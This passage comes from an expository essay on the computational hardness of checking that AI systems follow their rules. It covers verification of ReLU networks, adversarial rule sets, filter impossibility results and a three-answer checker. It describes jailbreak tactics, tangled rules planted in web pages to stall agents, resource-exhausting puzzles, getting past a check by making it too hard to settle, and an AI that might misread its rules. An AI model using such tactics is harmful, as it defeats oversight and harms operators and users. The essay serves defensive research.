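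*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hardness of exact verification doesn't depend on finely tuned weights, because adding a little random noise to them doesn't make the problem easy. But training changes weights in ways that are far from random, so the result doesn't determine how hard trained networks are to verify.

The competition shows that some of these problems are much easier than the worst case. Since α,β-CROWN left only 209 problems unsettled in the whole main track, it must have settled at least 871 of the 1,080 sentence problems, each in 20 seconds or less. It couldn't have gone through 10²⁹ regions in that time. Because each box is small, many of the boundaries probably miss it, which leaves the corresponding neurons stable. A rule that applies to every possible prompt isn't confined to a small box.

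### Explanations instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a different way to use structure. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, with every output coming from exactly one input. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such inputs. The chance of there being none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has none, there is almost certainly a reason.

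The conjecture is that some fast checker accepts at least one short explanation for each circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The checker may be wrong about the remaining circuits, so an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof. A checker that was always right would provide short certificates for a coNP-complete problem, which most researchers consider impossible.

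*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes replacing the random circuits with very wide neural networks that have random weights. If the function each neuron applies averages to zero, the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. ReLU neurons need their outputs shifted to meet this condition.

If a version of the conjecture holds for trained networks, then whenever a model never breaks a rule that a random network would often break, there should be a short explanation of why. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even a proof might not show how to find these explanations. The conjecture also wouldn't apply to a model that breaks the rule once in a billion prompts.

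### Why pessimism has a stronger case here

Finding a consistent interpretation of a rule set is NP-complete, and so is finding an input that makes a network break a rule, at least for ReLU networks. Most of the evidence that the second problem is harder comes from actual instances. A long specification might need a few thousand variables, and SAT solvers routinely handle millions. A language model with 76 billion parameters is a million times as large as the bigger of the two transformers in the competition's benchmark, and its developer would want a guarantee that covers every prompt, not just tiny changes to one image.

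People can also rewrite a tangled section of rules by splitting it up, removing a cross-reference or defining an ambiguous term, and then run the solver again. But nobody wrote a network's weights by hand, and retraining the network to make it easier to verify may reduce its accuracy. A verifier also needs an exact description of forbidden outputs, which is easy to write for "never refund more than €500" and very hard for "avoid harm".

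In practice, no one can prove that a current chatbot obeys all its rules on every input, whether or not P equals NP. For some rules, a developer doesn't need such a proof. If a small, separate program checks every refund before it goes through and blocks those above €500, the limit holds whatever the chatbot does, and only that program needs a proof.

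## Rule sets and prompts chosen by an adversary

Chip designs, refund policies and access rules come from people who want the checker to succeed. Young argues that evidence from such cases is not reassuring when safety is at stake, because an adversary looks for problems on which verification fails instead of sending typical ones: "Safety is determined by worst-case resilience, not average-case performance." The adversary might be a person, or the AI system itself if it has a motive to misread its rules. Young regards jailbreaking (using prompts that get a model to break its rules) as a search for hard instances that is already under way.

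If Young is right, no measurement of ordinary prompts can settle the matter. Even if a thousand prompts have low treewidth, the next one may not if a hostile person writes it. But how strong this objection is depends on how much of the formula that person controls and what they gain by making it hard.

### Who writes which part

| Author | Contribution | Likely to be hostile? | When a checker can examine it |
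|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Constitution | No | Before release |
| Operator | System prompt | Rarely | Before the product goes live |
| User | Request | Sometimes | When it arrives |
| Third party | Text in a document or web page | Sometimes | When the system reads it |

The developer has good reason to keep the constitution easy to check. An operator might be careless or hostile, but the developer can refuse to run a system prompt until it passes a check. An adversary therefore has to look for hard instances mostly in requests and documents. Documents add no rules if the system treats their text only as information, but current models don't reliably do this.

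The AI system controls its answers but not its rules, so it can't make a fixed constitution harder to check. If it also translates the rules into clauses, it writes the instance to be checked and could make that harder. A developer who distrusts the system should have something else do the translation.

### A rota with a treewidth of 30

Suppose a company sells restaurants an assistant that plans staff rotas. Its system prompt has one rule, that nobody may work late two evenings in a row. A restaurant manager wants a rota for 30 people over 30 evenings, which needs 900 terms, one for each person on each evening. A term has reading 1 if that person works late that evening. The company's rule links each person's evenings in a chain and doesn't connect different people, so the treewidth is 1. Working through the chains one bag at a time takes only 3,480 table rows.

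The manager then adds a sentence: "The staff list is in order of experience, and of any three people next to each other on it, at least one must work late each evening." This produces 840 rules with three terms each. The rules connect neighbours on the list, and together with the chains they form a 30 × 30 grid with some extra lines. This one sentence raises the treewidth from 1 to 30, so the tables would need about 1.9 trillion rows.

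Yet a valid rota is easy to find. One way is to number the people and the evenings from 1 to 30 and have each person work late whenever the two numbers add up to a multiple of three. Everyone then works late every third evening, and on any evening exactly one of any three neighbours is working late. A SAT solver would probably find a valid rota almost at once.

The manager isn't attacking anyone, but a hostile user could write hundreds of irregular rules that leave no such pattern, and might produce a formula that no solver can settle in a reasonable time. If the assistant then declines to plan the rota, the user has only wasted some computing time. The user gets past the company's rule only if the assistant treats an unsettled check as a pass.

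The user also can't make the company's own rules harder to check, and those rules passed their check before the product went on sale. The assistant can therefore ignore the user's additions and keep following the original rules.

### Three kinds of hardness

How easily a hostile user can find hard rules depends on what kind of hardness the problem has.

Young's theorem concerns only worst-case hardness, which means that every fast algorithm fails on some instances. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes a slightly stronger result by Nancy Lynch. If a problem isn't in P, a single set of instances is hard for every algorithm, meaning that each algorithm solves only finitely many of them within any given polynomial time bound. But Lynch's theorem doesn't guarantee a fast way to produce these instances.

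A problem is average-case hard for a given source of instances if every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of what the source produces. Anyone who can run the source can therefore get hard instances by drawing a few samples.

The standard candidate for generating hard formulas is random 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with a probability of one half. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly all formulas are satisfiable and solvers quickly find a solution, while with many, nearly all are unsatisfiable and solvers soon run into contradictions. The shift from satisfiable to unsatisfiable comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) shows a pronounced peak in solving time. A rule set with 1,000 terms would need about 4,270 random rules to reach that ratio, and it would look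 nothing like an ordinary request.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) note in *Average-Case Complexity* that researchers believe random 3-SAT is hard for some numbers of clauses, but that no one has proved it. There is a proof for CDCL solvers. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed that a random formula usually has no short resolution proof of unsatisfiability unless it has far more clauses than variables. Pigeonhole formulas also lack short resolution proofs, which is why they defeat these solvers.

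Cryptographic hardness means that someone can produce a hard instance together with its answer. It relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If we choose a secret input and compute the output, the formula "some input gives this output" is satisfiable, and only we know a solution. The SHA-256 formulas in solver benchmarks are built this way. Random formulas can also be generated with a hidden solution. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) reports that some of these are intractable for established local-search solvers, even fairly far from the 4.27 threshold. Such solvers start from a complete assignment and change it step by step.

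Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that if one-way functions exist, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, and that if NP contains such problems, then P and NP differ. Nobody has proved the converse of either implication, so even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that anyone can produce hard rule sets on demand. A cautious defender should still assume that attackers can, since much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

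### Attacking a known checker

Worst-case hardness helps an attacker who knows exactly how the checker works. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that anyone with the description of a fast algorithm that fails to solve SAT can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong.

The proof turns the algorithm against itself. Take the claim "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which this algorithm finds no solution". For a length at which the algorithm fails, the claim is true, and one can write it as a satisfiable formula. The attacker gives this formula to the algorithm and asks it to find a solution one variable at a time:

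- If it answers "unsatisfiable", that is a mistake.
- If it finds a solution, the solution spells out another satisfiable formula, one that the algorithm can't solve. The attacker then tries that one.
- If it answers "satisfiable" but gets stuck, it has accepted a formula and rejected both of the formulas that result from fixing the next variable. At least one of these three answers is wrong.

The formulas would be impractical as prompts, because they have to describe the algorithm's entire run. They also depend on the algorithm, so an attacker would need new ones for a different checker. But the theorem implies that if P and NP differ, no fast checker does well on every source of rule sets that a computer can efficiently generate, so a solver's good record on one source doesn't carry over to all the others.

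### Filters and expensive puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptographic assumptions to prove limits on filters that screen a model's prompts or answers. Under these assumptions, there are models for which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The paper proves a related result for filters that screen answers.

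Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real damage, as in 2016, when an attacker used a seemingly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million. Their theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every untrusted model, but it doesn't show that any model now in use is one for which fast filtering fails.

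They also require the filter to accept innocent prompts, since one that rejected everything would be safe but useless. This leaves a filter worse off than a rule checker, which can report that it has no verdict if it runs out of time. A filter in their setting has no sign that it has failed, because the harmful prompts look just like the innocent ones.

Attackers can also use hard problems to raise a provider's costs without making the model break a rule. *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can, with little effort, produce logic puzzles that keep reasoning models running for dozens of minutes. A tool-based defence reduced the models' token use by 90% on average.

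### Are jailbreaks hard instances?

Familiar jailbreaks don't look like hard instances. A user might ask for forbidden content as part of a story, or in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. Neither trick adds a complex set of conflicting rules, and a person who reads the answer can often see immediately that it breaks a rule. The model fails in such cases even though compliance is easy to check, which suggests a weakness in what it learned.

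Nobody seems to have tested Young's explanation directly, and studies of logic puzzles give mixed indirect evidence. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave random 3-SAT formulas to language models. The solver's effort peaked near the threshold, but the models' reported effort didn't follow this pattern, and many models tended to call every formula satisfiable. But Yang and colleagues found that models generally write longer answers to Sudoku and similar puzzles when the puzzle causes more conflicts for a solver.

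The two studies measured effort differently. Zhang and colleagues asked the models how many branches they had explored, but a model's answer may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. Yang and colleagues measured the length of the output, but making a model work longer on a puzzle is different from making it misbehave.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by translating successful jailbreaks and failed attempts of similar length on the same topics into clauses, then counting the conflicts a solver produces on each. If Young is right, the successful jailbreaks should produce more conflicts.

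Researchers could also change a jailbreak's wording but keep its logic. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this with logic problems by reordering clauses, adding filler and renaming variables. If the jailbreak stops working after such changes, it depended on its wording. If it still works after them but fails when they simplify the pattern of interactions, that would support Young's argument.

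If most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses the model learned in training, better training and separate checks of each answer should help, however complex the rules are. Attackers might then turn to hard instances, so defenders still need a plan for those.

### A checker with a third answer

A checker doesn't have to settle every rule set. It can reply "consistent", "inconsistent" or "not settled within the budget". One version would work like this:

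1. Use a fast greedy method to find a tree decomposition of the combined rules.
2. If its width is at most a set limit, such as 20, fill in the tables and give the verdict.
3. If the width is above the limit, decline the rule set. A more generous checker would first try a SAT solver with a time limit.
4. Give a verdict from the solver only if a separate program has confirmed its interpretation or proof. Otherwise, reply "not settled".

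This checker is sound but not complete. Its verdicts are correct no matter who wrote the formula, but some formulas get no verdict. It gives up generality, one of the three properties in Agarwal's trilemma.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a formal version called an errorless heuristic scheme. The user chooses δ, the largest share of instances the algorithm may leave unanswered, and the algorithm must run in time polynomial in n/δ, where n is the size of the instance. If the time grows as (n/δ)², for example, reducing the unanswered share from 1% to 0.1% takes 100 times as long.

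That limit on the unsettled share applies only to instances from one source. An adversary who supplies other instances could raise the share to 100%, but couldn't cause a wrong verdict. Young's objection is therefore correct about how often such a checker succeeds, but it is no reason to distrust the verdicts.

### What the third answer costs

The most obvious drawback is that the checker refuses some honest users. With a treewidth limit of 20 and no solver to fall back on, it would turn away the restaurant manager, even though the rota has a simple solution. The greedy method can also overestimate the treewidth, which makes the checker reject rule sets that are within the limit. In return, the operator gets a predictable running time.

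Even if a service refuses few requests, most of those it refuses can come from honest people. Suppose it receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its checker can't settle the hostile ones or 0.1% of the rest. The service then declines about 1,100 requests, about 1,000 of them legitimate. Defences against instructions planted in documents involve a similar trade-off. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who argue that fixed policies either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

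Attackers can also exploit the refusals. An attacker could plant tangled rules in a web page to stop someone else's shopping agent from completing a purchase. The agent could ignore all rules in web pages, but then it might also ignore a seller's genuine terms. Because every unsettled check uses up the whole budget, a hostile user could also run up costs by triggering many of them, so the operator would need a limit for each user.

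An operator who loses customers over refusals may be tempted to let through requests that the check hasn't settled. Young's objection would then apply in full, because an attacker could get past the check by making it too hard to finish.

The third answer also doesn't help against an attacker who phrases a request so that the translation misses a conflict, or who exploits a vague word such as "harmful".
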